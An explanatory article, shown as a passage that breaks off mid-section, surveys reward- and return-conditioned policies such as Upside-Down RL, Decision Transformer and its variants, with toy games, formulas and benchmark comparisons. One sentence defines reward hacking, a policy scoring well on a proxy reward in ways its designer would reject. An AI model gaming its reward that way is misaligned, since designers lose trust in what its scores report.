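# Steering sequence-model policies at test time with automatic reward signals instead of human preference labels

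## Rewards, preference labels and three ways to steer a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses actions one after another and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Its *policy* is the rule that picks each action from what the program has observed so far, usually a neural network in current systems. Engineers normally set a policy's goal during training, but some policies take a reward signal as an input, so a user can change their behaviour at *test time*, after training, when the network's weights stay fixed. A better-known way to shape behaviour is to train on *preference labels*, people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. ChatGPT was trained this way.

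### A game of four moves

This section uses a toy game to define its terms. A counter starts on square 0 of a strip, and the player makes four moves. Each move is either "right", which moves the counter one square and subtracts 1 point, or "wait", which subtracts nothing. A small coin on square 1 is worth 2 points, and a large coin on square 3 is worth 10.

The *state* is whatever matters for the next choice, here the counter's square and the number of moves left. The *action* is "right" or "wait". The *reward* is the number of points that a move brings, and the *reward function* is the rule that computes it. One complete game is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. Here is one:

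| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square 0, 4 moves left | right | 2 − 1 = 1 | 9 |
| 2 | square 1, 3 moves left | wait | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | square 1, 2 moves left | right | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | square 2, 1 move left | right | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode: 1 + 0 − 1 + 9 = 9. The *return-to-go* counts only what is still to come, including the present step:

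return-to-go at step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T), where T is the last step.

It can rise as well as fall. The third move costs a point, so once the player has paid it, more lies ahead than before. (Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor below 1. The sums here leave it out.)

### From recorded play to a policy

A *sequence model* is a network, usually a transformer, trained to predict the next item in a sequence. In text, the next item is a word or part of a word. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, so the same kind of network can learn to predict the next action from those before it. To use the network as a policy, one feeds in the current state, carries out the predicted action, appends the new state and repeats.

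A language model fits this description, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training usually treats the whole response as one action with one score.

Often the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot play the game itself. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning, and it is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the learner cannot try an unrecorded action and see what happens. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*.

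Suppose the recordings of the toy game hold five episodes, with R for "right" and W for "wait". RWRR, RRRW and WRRR each returned 9, while RWWW and WWWR each returned 1. A network that copies this data will open with "right" 60 per cent of the time and reproduce the poor episodes along with the good ones. *Return conditioning* adds the return-to-go to the network's input during training. At test time the user supplies a *target return* in its place. With a target of 9, only the three good episodes match, and two of them open with "right". If the policy plays "right" and earns 1 point, the target drops to 8, and the recordings with that return-to-go from square 1 reach the large coin. With a target of 1, the same network mostly waits.

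If the target is 5, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises, because no recorded episode returned 5 and none can in this game.

### Scores from people and scores from programs

In the toy game the reward function is a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody can write such lines for "a clear and helpful explanation", and preference training exists for cases like that. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a single number, so that its scores account for the choices people made. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

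P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split. A score 1 point higher for A predicts that people choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a score 2 points higher predicts about 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and the scores have no natural zero. Fitting adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs.

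The last stage trains the policy to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from where it started:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. KL measures how much the two policies' response distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT followed, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage.

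When a task has something to check, a program can supply the score instead. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer from the response and gives 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests. For a game or a simulated robot, the simulator computes the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, notes that such a check takes almost no resources to run, returns the same score every time and is unaffected by flattery. It also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that even in mathematics, a rule can have trouble with proofs or with the many equivalent ways to write one answer.

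### Three ways to steer at test time

Everything so far except the target return concerns training. A user who wants to steer a trained policy with rewards has three main options.

The user can **set a target return**, and the policy produces actions of the kind that led to such returns in the training data. In *Decision Transformer*, for example, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) steered a transformer through Atari games by giving it the score they wanted. The user can only set a target for the reward that labelled the data, so a policy trained on the coin game can be given a target of 9 points but has no input for "stay off square 2".

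**The user can supply a new reward function that scores each step**, or a sample of its values, and the policy adapts to it. For example, the controller of a simulated walker might receive a function that gives one point for every step in which the body moves backwards. This method can express goals that nobody had in mind when the data was recorded, but training is much more demanding because it has to prepare the network for reward functions it wasn't trained on.

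One way to steer a trained policy is to **show it the rewards it has already earned**. The model makes an attempt, a scorer grades it, and both go into the input for the next attempt. *Reward Is Enough*, a 2025 paper on language models as in-context reinforcement learners, does this with text. The user doesn't need to know what total reward is achievable, but the method requires several attempts and a scorer that is available throughout.

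### Where a score comes from and when it acts

Discussions of "automatic rewards versus human preferences" tend to conflate where the score comes from with whether it is used in training or at test time. The score may come from a rule, an outcome label (a record of whether an attempt succeeded), or a model fitted to such labels or to human preferences.

Most combinations of signal and method exist. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned from rule-based checks during training. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, and can then rank new candidate answers at test time. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared plans for repairing damage that a computer-operating agent had done. A reward model trained on their choices then steered the agent at test time by picking the best of several candidate plans, so the signal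 came entirely from human preferences.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) allows almost any source of reward. An outside evaluator scores a complete response, and the method searches for small vectors to add to the model's internal state just before it produces each word, while the weights stay frozen. The evaluator can be a black box, so it could be either a unit test or a reward model trained on preferences.

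If a policy steered by a rule at test time beats one trained on preference labels, we can't tell from the result alone whether the improvement came from using a rule instead of labels or from steering at test time instead of training.

Rewards also differ in how automatic they are. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that once a person has supplied a reference answer or a test suite, scoring needs no further human help, but each new task needs a new answer or suite. Rubrics are partly automatic, since somebody has to choose the criteria and weights, or choose the model that writes them, but no person is needed to calculate the reward. For a prompt that asks for museum exhibits, one criterion might be that the response names exactly five artefacts and another that it conveys a sense of mystery. A language model acting as judge scores each criterion 0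 or 1. In the scheme that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, the reward is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the total positive weight. With weights of 3 and 2 for two merits and −1 for a fault, a response that has the first merit and the fault scores (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4.

Once a reward model has been trained on preference labels, it also runs without people. In the coin game, a person chose to make the large coin worth 10. Each of these scores is a *proxy reward*, a computed quantity that stands in for what its designer wanted. A policy can score well on a proxy reward in ways the designer would reject, which is called *reward hacking*.

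### Upside-Down RL and Reward-Conditioned Policies

The idea of feeding a desired reward into a policy took its present form in 2019. Standard reinforcement learning predicts how much reward an action will bring and then prefers actions with high predictions. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, whose drafts go back to December 2017, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed using the reward as an input and predicting the action instead. The training examples come from recorded runs. Between any two moments in a run, the agent received some amount of reward in some amount of time, so the actions it took are a correct example of how to obtain that much reward in that much time. Schmidhuber counts roughly half a million such examples in a single run of 1,000 steps.

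Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built the working version. Their network takes a state, a desired return and a desired number of steps, and outputs a probability for each action. In a small enough game, counting would do the job:

P(action | state, return, steps) = matching stretches of play that begin with the action / all matching stretches.

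This calculation gave "right" a two-in-three chance above. The network replaces the count where exact matches are rare. After each step, a loop subtracts that step's reward from the desired return and reduces the number of remaining steps by one. To improve over time, the program stores its best episodes and trains on them. It then runs new episodes with a desired return between the stored episodes' average and one standard deviation above it, and adds the new episodes to the store.

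The method had mixed but respectable results on four control tasks, with 20 runs each. It comfortably beat two standard algorithms on a dodging game, trailed one of them on LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft), and was much slower than competing algorithms at balancing a double pendulum. When the experimenters withheld all reward until the end of the episode, the upside-down agent kept much of its performance, while the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed badly or failed.

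Srivastava and colleagues varied the return they requested from a trained LunarLander agent. Requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98, even though most of the later training had used only high-scoring episodes. Some other agents failed to produce very low returns on request. The researchers also concede that hindsight shows only what *can* lead to a given return, which may be much worse than the best way to get it when outcomes depend on chance.

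Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method independently. Their starting observation is that a mediocre episode is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. They also derived the method from a standard problem: raise the expected return without straying too far from the recorded behaviour. The solution splits in two, with τ for a trajectory and Z for its return:

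new p(τ | Z) ∝ recorded p(τ | Z)

new p(Z) ∝ recorded p(Z) · e^(Z/β)

The policy should therefore copy the recorded behaviour unchanged for any given return. All the improvement comes from conditioning on high returns more often, and β controls how strongly to favour them.

Their experiments give some reason for caution about asking a policy for a total reward, or return. A second variant replaced the return with the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same state. It clearly beat the return-based variant on all four benchmark tasks. In an offline test on a million recorded steps per task from a half-trained policy, the advantage variant did better than the policy that made the recordings, while the return variant did about as well as plain copying. Neither matched the best conventional algorithms of the time. Kumar and colleagues reported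 238 points on LunarLander for the advantage variant and about 150 for Upside-Down RL, but the extended version of the Srivastava paper reports an average above 200 for Upside-Down RL, so the gap is probably due more to implementation than to the idea.

Both groups found that the network learned poorly if they only appended the desired return to the state. They had to let the return multiply signals inside the network so that it was hard to ignore. The networks were small and trained mostly on data they gathered themselves. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the approach had its greatest success later, with transformers and fixed sets of recorded episodes.

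## Decision Transformer: asking a policy for a total score

In 2021 Chen and colleagues applied return conditioning to the kind of transformer that generates text, and trained it on fixed sets of recorded episodes. Most later work on asking a policy for a total score starts from their model, Decision Transformer. Their experiments mainly tested how well it performs when the target is very high. Delivering the score a user asks for, high or low, is a different ability, and papers from 2021 and 2026 report nearly opposite results on it for the same simulated robot.

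### An episode as a sequence

The model reads an episode in this form:

R(1), s(1), a(1), R(2), s(2), a(2), …, R(T), s(T), a(T)

Here R(t) is the return-to-go at step t, s(t) the state and a(t) the action. Chen and colleagues used the return-to-go instead of the reward because the action should depend on the reward the user still wants, which past rewards don't specify. The return-to-go and the state come before the action in each step, so the network has both when it predicts the action.

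Each return, state and action in the sequence is a *token*. A separate learned layer for each of the three types turns its tokens into vectors, all of the same length. For Atari games, a small image network processes the screen image. The model adds a vector that marks the time step. It takes only the last K steps as input, which makes 3K tokens. K was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari.

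The transformer combines the tokens through *attention*. For each token, it computes a weight for every token so far and averages their contents using those weights. The weights add up to 1, so if the states get nearly all the weight, little is left for the returns.

Training consists of drawing K-step stretches from the recordings and predicting the recorded action at each state. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the loss is the average of

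(recorded action − predicted action)²

and for button presses it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded button. This is ordinary imitation with one extra input. No reward appears in the loss. Training therefore makes the network use R(t) only as far as R(t) helps to predict what the recorded player did next, which matters a good deal later on.

### The loop at test time

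The user chooses R(1), the target return. As in Upside-Down RL, the program then subtracts each reward that the policy earns:

R(t+1) = R(t) − r(t)

Suppose the policy plays right, right, right, wait in the coin game from the previous section. The table shows the return-to-go input at each step for a user who asked for 9 points and for a user who asked for 1.

| Step | Action | Reward | Input, target 9 | Input, target 1 |
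|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | right | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | wait | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| After the end | | | 0 | −8 |

The number left over at the end is always the target minus the achieved return. The user who wanted 9 points got exactly that, but the user who wanted 1 got a policy that didn't respond to the request and overshot by 8. From the fourth step on, this policy also receives an input of −8, which appears in no recorded episode, so its training doesn't determine what it should do.

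### The 2021 scores

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded while an agent learned to play. They trained three copies of the model per game and scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player. They mainly compared the model with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and lowers the estimates for actions that the data doesn't support. They also trained their own network without the return input, which makes it plain imitation, and trained a version of plain imitation on only the best tenth of the data.

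| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation | Imitation of best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer beat CQL on Breakout, but its three runs varied so much (a spread of 97.5) that the size of its lead is uncertain. On Qbert, CQL scored almost seven times as much as Decision Transformer, which did no better than plain imitation even with a target return.

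The next tests used three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. The robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, earn reward mostly by moving forward, and D4RL scales their scores so that an expert policy gets 100. Each robot has three datasets. *Medium* comes from one half-trained policy with about a third of an expert's score. *Medium-replay* holds everything an agent did while learning to reach that level. *Medium-expert* mixes the half-trained policy's episodes with an expert's. Across the nine datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9.

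That lead disappeared in a later comparison. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the same nine combinations that average about 77 for CQL and 75 for Decision Transformer. Decision Transformer's average barely changed from the earlier comparison, while CQL's rose by 13 points. These results suggest only that return conditioning is competitive with the older methods on these tasks.

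Decision Transformer has a clearer advantage when the reward arrives late. In the Key-to-Door task, the player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. Both methods were trained on 10,000 episodes of players moving at random, who succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Decision Transformer then succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. CQL has to pass its estimates back from the door to the key one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go at the key already includes the reward at the door.

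Chen and colleagues then changed the Hopper data so that each episode gave its whole reward at the last step. Decision Transformer dropped from 107.6 to 107.3 on medium-expert, from 67.6 to 60.7 on medium and from 82.7 to 78.5 on medium-replay. CQL fell much further, to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0 in the same order. Because the test-time loop has no reward to subtract until the end, the user's target stays unchanged in the input for the whole episode.

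### Imitating only the best episodes

Chen and colleagues tested whether asking for a high return is just a roundabout way of throwing away the bad data. They sorted the recorded steps by the return of the episode they came from, kept the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent, and trained an ordinary imitation policy on those steps.

The D4RL results mostly support the sceptical view that Decision Transformer does no better than imitating the best episodes. Across the medium and medium-replay datasets, including those for a fourth robot, a reaching arm, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, imitating the best 10 per cent of the data averaged 56.7, and imitating all of it averaged 39.5. In Key-to-Door, imitating only the successful episodes did as well as Decision Transformer (95.1 against 94.6 per cent with 10,000 episodes).

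On Atari the filter failed badly (last column of the table above). The best tenth of 500,000 steps is only 50,000 steps, too few to learn to play from pixels. Decision Transformer can also use mediocre episodes to learn what the screen shows and how the game responds, because the return input lets it distinguish bad play from good. The return input therefore helps when data is scarce. With plentiful data, a filter does about as well, but finding the best cut-off requires trying several policies in the real environment.

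However, a filtered policy plays at only one level. A user who wanted a weaker video game opponent would have to filter and train again. The case for steering Decision Transformer therefore depends on whether it can play at many levels on request.

### Does the policy deliver the score that the user requests?

The benchmark scores above don't show whether the achieved return follows the target, because those runs used only high targets. For Atari, the targets were one or five times the best return in the data. Chen and colleagues separately varied the target over a wide range and plotted the achieved return against it. They report a high correlation on every task, and the two matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, targets above the best return in the data still had some effect.

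Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found almost no response on HalfCheetah. They tried targets from the score of a random policy to that of an expert in steps of 100 points, about 125 targets for this robot, and ran 30 episodes for each. Their error measure is the root mean squared difference between target and achieved scores on D4RL's scale:

M = √( (1/n) · Σ (achieved score − target score)² )

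RADT and Q-ALIGN DT are designed to make the policy follow its target more closely. QT and QCS are variants of Decision Transformer that use estimates of future reward to reach higher scores. The HalfCheetah results are below.

| HalfCheetah data | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | QCS | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 17.8 |
| Medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 12.4 |
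| Medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 44.0 | 1.2 |

Decision Transformer usually scores about 43 on the medium data. A policy that scored 43 every time, whatever the target, would have an error of about 30 over targets spread evenly from 0 to 100. The measured error of 29.2 is what one would expect if the target had no effect.

But a policy that hit every target up to 43 exactly and stayed at 43 for anything higher would still have an error of about 25, because more than half of the targets are out of its reach. On the medium-replay data, where the usual score is about 37, the error would be about 29 for a policy that hit every target up to 37 and stayed there for higher ones, and about 32 for a policy that ignored the target. The two errors are so close that the measure is barely useful for distinguishing these policies on that dataset, and Decision Transformer's error of 30.9 lies between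 them.

In a third set of measurements, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024, *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*) used only seven targets per dataset, but spaced them between the bottom 5 per cent and the top 5 per cent of the recorded returns, so every target was within the range of the data.

| | Chen and colleagues | Tanaka and colleagues | Yang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | A wide range | Seven, within the recorded range | About 125, from random to expert |
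| Measure | Plot | Mean absolute error; recorded range = 100 | Root mean squared error; expert = 100 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Almost perfect match | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | No test | 36.9 | 29.2 |

On medium-replay data, Decision Transformer missed the requested score by 7.2 per cent of the range. This agrees with the 2021 plot, which used medium-replay data for all the robots. On medium data it missed by 36.9 per cent, worse than a policy that always scored the middle of the range, which would miss by about 29 per cent.

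So the 2021 and 2026 results are probably both right about what they measured. An agent's whole learning history contains poor, fair and decent running, and the network can connect each with its return. A single half-trained policy runs in much the same way every time, so training on its recordings does little to make the network use the return. Tanaka and colleagues also blame the heavily lopsided returns in this dataset. No dataset of half-trained running shows how to run like an expert, so the upper part of the 2026 sweep requires running that was not in the model's training data.

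Yang and Zhang's result for RADT on HalfCheetah medium-replay doesn't fit this account so neatly. They measured an error of 50.2, compared with only 1.8 in the designers' own test. That is much worse than if the policy hadn't responded to the target at all, and a policy that merely levelled off at its ceiling couldn't do so badly. Perhaps RADT breaks down when the target is far outside the data because it depends more heavily on the target. Or there may have been a problem in the retraining. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

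### Why a network can learn to disregard its target

One reason is the training loss. If the last 20 steps already show how good the recorded player was, the return-to-go does little to help predict their next action. When Chen and colleagues let their model see only the current step, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9. One of their hypotheses was that the history lets the transformer identify which policy generated the actions. This helps during training, but at test time the history consists of the model's own earlier moves, so a strong start would tend to produce more strong play even if the user asked for a lower score.

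Tanaka and colleagues examined a model they had trained on medium-replay data from Ant, a four-legged robot. The first attention layer put most of its weight on states and very little on returns-to-go, but attention weights in one layer are weak evidence about what a whole network uses. During episodes, the return-to-go fell in almost a straight line and ended far below zero for every target, further below than the −8 in the coin game. This is better evidence, because a policy that responded to its target would slow down as the remaining return approached zero.

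How often the target appears in the data matters as well. Yang and Zhang restate a 2022 theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues about policies trained this way on unlimited data:

average shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here H is the number of steps, and ε limits the chance that a reward or a next state differs from the usual one. The recorded behaviour must achieve the target with probability at least α from every starting state. In a fully deterministic task ε is 0 and the shortfall vanishes, as long as the target occurs in the data at all. The simulated robots are close to that case. (Tasks with real randomness have a further problem, which the next section takes up.)

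Because real datasets are finite, the bound has another term, which also grows as α shrinks. This term falls only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The policy can therefore fall short of a rare target even when chance plays no part. The theorem limits only how far the policy falls short, so it doesn't cover overshooting, which happened with Ant.

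### Changing the network so that the target counts

Tanaka and colleagues built RADT (Return-Aligned Decision Transformer) around the observation that states and returns compete for the same attention. They separated the returns-to-go from the states and actions and added a second attention step, in which each state or action token attends only to returns-to-go. The attention weights still sum to 1, so all of the weight in this step goes to returns.

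They also let the return-to-go rescale each state and action token directly:

new token = (1 + γ) × normalised token + β

A small network computes γ and β from the return-to-go of the same step. The two groups that developed return conditioning in 2019 had already found that the desired return needs to multiply signals inside the network. The original Decision Transformer only placed the desired return next to the other inputs, and RADT restores the multiplication.

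Averaged over twelve combinations of robot and dataset, the error fell from about 19.5 to 10.8. On Atari it fell in all four games, most of all in Qbert, from 184 to 41. (An error above 100 means the typical miss was larger than the whole range of targets.) Tanaka and colleagues also removed one part at a time and found that, for the robots, the rescaling mattered more than the extra attention. On Hopper, the version without rescaling had 93 per cent of Decision Transformer's error, compared with 36 per cent for the full design. Training took about 28 per cent longer.

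These results are the best evidence that part of the problem was how the model was connected to the target. But RADT's error on HalfCheetah medium data was 36.3, almost the same as before. A better connection can't help much if the recordings contain almost no variation to learn from.

### Penalising the wrong order

Yang and Zhang changed the training objective instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a second network that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. A higher target should never lead to an action with a lower estimated value. To enforce this, training runs the policy twice on the same stretch of an episode, once with the recorded returns-to-go and once with all of them shifted by a random amount. It adds a penalty to the loss only when the estimated value moves in the opposite direction to the shift, and the penalty equals the size of that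 move.

Suppose the shift is +1,000 points. If the estimated value of the chosen action falls from 4,800 to 4,500, the penalty is 300. If it rises instead, whether to 4,900 or 6,000, the penalty is zero. The rule enforces only the order of the values because value estimates from fixed data are often wrong in scale. The policy still has to learn how much better the action should be by imitating the recordings. When Yang and Zhang tried a version that kept pushing the values apart after their order was already right, the Walker score on medium data fell from 95.1 to 14.3.

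A value network that learns only from the recorded behaviour can't identify anything better, so Q-ALIGN DT also updates it with the actions the policy chooses when given a target higher than the recorded one. When the value network was instead frozen after an initial training phase, the average error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase was at low targets, where the policy often collapsed within the first few steps.

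Q-ALIGN DT's average error over all nine datasets was 9.0, against 21.4 for Decision Transformer, though RADT did better than Q-ALIGN DT in two of the three Hopper tests. On the HalfCheetah medium data, the error fell from 29.2 to 12.4, mostly because Q-ALIGN DT can reach a score of about 65, where Decision Transformer's ceiling was 43. A policy that hit every target up to 65 and then levelled off would have an error of about 12, so Q-ALIGN DT seems to follow its target almost perfectly up to its ceiling. With a ceiling of 43, such a policy would have an error of about 25. The medium-expert result is clearer evidence of better steering, because Decision Transformer could already score about 87 there and the error still fell from 19.8 to 1.2.

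Yang and Zhang also used the target score to control speed. HalfCheetah's reward is mostly its forward speed, so a given total corresponds to a given speed. They tested policies trained on the usual data on a different task, in which the robot loses points for deviating from a prescribed speed. They tried 40 targets each for the slowest and fastest speeds, then interpolated linearly between the best two to set targets for the speeds in between. Over 200-step episodes, Q-ALIGN DT lost an average of 142 points and Decision Transformer lost 765. A method that had trained on the speed task and also received short demonstrations lost 39.

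The approach depends on usable value estimates. The rank correlation between these estimates and the achieved returns was 0.94 on Hopper medium data but 0.26 in a maze task with rare rewards, where the estimates give the ordering penalty much less useful information.

### Checking candidate actions before moving

Pei and colleagues do the checking at test time. Their system, Doctor, trains one transformer both to fill in missing parts of an episode and to estimate the value of an action. At each step it takes the user's current target and does the following:

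1. It draws a number of targets from a narrow band around the requested one.
2. It generates a candidate action for each of them.
3. It estimates the value of every candidate.
4. It carries out the candidate whose value is closest to the original target.

With a target of 50 and candidate actions valued at 41, 49 and 58, Doctor picks the one valued at 49. If the target were 90, it would pick the one valued at 58, so a target too high to reach produces the highest-valued candidate.

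The logic gives a simple error bound for a single decision:

|target − true value of the chosen action| ≤ ρ + 2ε

ρ is the gap between the target and the closest candidate, and ε is the largest mistake in the value estimates for these candidates. The mistake counts twice because the estimate can make the best candidate look worse and another look better. Drawing more candidates shrinks ρ but does nothing about ε.

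The check reduced the average miss on medium data from 26.2 to 16.2 for HalfCheetah, from 28.6 to 12.0 for Walker, and from 12.9 to 10.4 for Hopper. These figures are averages of three runs, which varied widely. Pei and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring episodes from the Hopper and Walker medium-replay data to test the methods when good play is rare, and Doctor stayed closer to the requested returns than Decision Transformer did. More candidates helped, up to 300, the most they tried. Because the network processes all candidates in parallel, decision time rose only from 0.010 to 0.013 seconds.

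Low targets are still hard to hit. In a maze demonstration, targets of 10, 40 and 80 led to returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The definition of value may be part of the reason. Pei and colleagues define an action's ideal value by the return from the *best* continuation, and train their estimates to lean in that direction. If a user asks for 1 point in the coin game, the check can't distinguish between "right" and "wait" as first moves, because 9 points are still within reach after either one and both therefore have a value of 9. A policy can get a low score by playing badly over many moves, even if no single move looks bad.

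### Higher scores can come with worse steering

Researchers have usually ranked these models by their highest scores, which has led some designs away from steering. QT is a clear case because its training objective combines imitation with a bonus for actions with high estimated value, whatever the target is. QCS also trains its policy on value estimates. The table combines two sets of results from Yang and Zhang for the nine robot datasets.

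| Method | Sum of scores | Average steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 685.4 | 21.4 |
| QT | 808.6 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 812.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 856.9 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score almost 20% higher than Decision Transformer, but their error in matching the requested score is about 50% larger. On Walker medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7. A policy that always scored 100 would have an error of about 58, so QT was evidently scoring near its maximum whatever the user requested. This is fine for someone who only wants the best performance, but it makes QT useless to a game designer who needs a beginner-level opponent.

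Q-ALIGN DT has the highest total and the lowest error in the same table, so the conflict isn't inevitable. Its penalty lets value estimates shape how the policy responds to different targets, while QT's bonus pushes the policy towards higher totals whatever the target. A leaderboard of top scores would show both methods as improvements but not this difference.

### When nobody knows a sensible number

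All of this assumes that the user can name a reasonable target. Chen and colleagues used their knowledge of each task to choose one. For Hopper and Walker, they based the target on expert performance. For HalfCheetah, they asked for about half the expert score because that worked better with lower-quality data. Someone with a new task and no expert score can't choose a target this way, and a wrong guess can fall outside the range of scores in the data.

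An appendix to Decision Transformer sketches a way for the model to choose its own target return. The task was to find the shortest path through a network of 20 points, with 1,000 random walks as training data. The researchers trained the model to predict the return as well as the action, then weighted its return predictions in favour of short paths. The model used these weighted predictions to set a target at each step, and its paths were close to the shortest possible. About 16 per cent of them were new, put together from pieces of different walks.

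Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, made this idea work for 41 Atari games with a single network. A fixed target would be particularly awkward here, because a good score in one game is a poor one in another. They placed the return after the screen in the sequence, so the network predicts how the game is likely to go before it chooses an action. At test time they draw the target R from these predictions after tilting them upwards:

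weight of R ∝ P(R | game so far) · exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

Returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100, with each reward counted as −1, 0 or +1, and the constant κ is 10. Suppose the network gives returns of 10, 40 and 90 probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 per cent. The tilt changes these to about 6, 29 and 65 per cent, so the program will usually choose 90 as its target. If the network had given 90 a probability of one in a million, the tilt would have raised it to about 1 in 5,000. The tilt therefore favours targets that are high but still plausible. The program draws a new target at every step instead of subtracting rewards from the old one.

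The exponential factor has the same form as the one Kumar, Peng and Levine derived in 2019. Lee and colleagues apply it only at test time, so they can change κ without retraining.

The training data was about 4.1 billion unfiltered steps from agents at every stage of learning. The largest model, with 200 million parameters, reached 126 per cent of human performance on a measure that averages the middle half of the results. The agents that produced the data had averaged 101 per cent. The same kind of network without a return input did worse in 31 of the 41 games. Separate agents for each game were still better than the shared network. Training was so slow that there was only one run.

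They also repeated the comparison with filtered data, using smaller models. Training on only the top 10 per cent of episodes improved imitation, but the return-conditioned model trained on all the episodes beat both the improved imitation model and a return-conditioned model trained on the filtered episodes. Keeping the mediocre data therefore helped at this scale, as it had in the small Atari experiment of 2021.

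The drawback is that the user no longer sets the target score. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that a person specifies the target in the original model, while the multi-game version derives it from predicted returns. This suits someone who wants strong play in an unfamiliar game, but choosing a particular level of play still requires knowing what level each score represents and having a model that plays to the score it is given.

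Even a sensible target score doesn't specify one behavior. In the coin game, three different recorded episodes return 9 points. In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) object to return conditioning because futures with very different movements can have nearly the same total, which gives the policy little information about which one to produce. Their model replaces the total with a learned summary of the future, which a separate network predicts from the recent past, and it can train on recordings without any rewards. The summary gives the policy a richer signal, but a person can't simply type it in. To give the policy a new goal, Ni and colleagues adjust its weights again, using new episodes and a network that estimates the new reward.

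## Why asking for a high return can select lucky gambles

In the previous section, return conditioning failed mostly because the network made too little use of its target. Even a network that uses the target perfectly can choose badly when outcomes depend on chance, because it copies whatever the recorded player did before a good result, including results that were due to luck.

### A gamble and a sure thing

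*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a one-move game with three actions. The safe action always pays 1 point. The small gamble pays 1 point half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The large gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The recorded player chose at random, so each action makes up a third of the data.

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of a return of 1 | Average return | Share chosen with target 1 |
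|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Small gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Large gamble | 1/3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the small gamble:

P(small gamble | return 1) = (1/3 · 1/2) / (1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 0) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

So a policy with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

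although the safe action would deliver the requested point every time.

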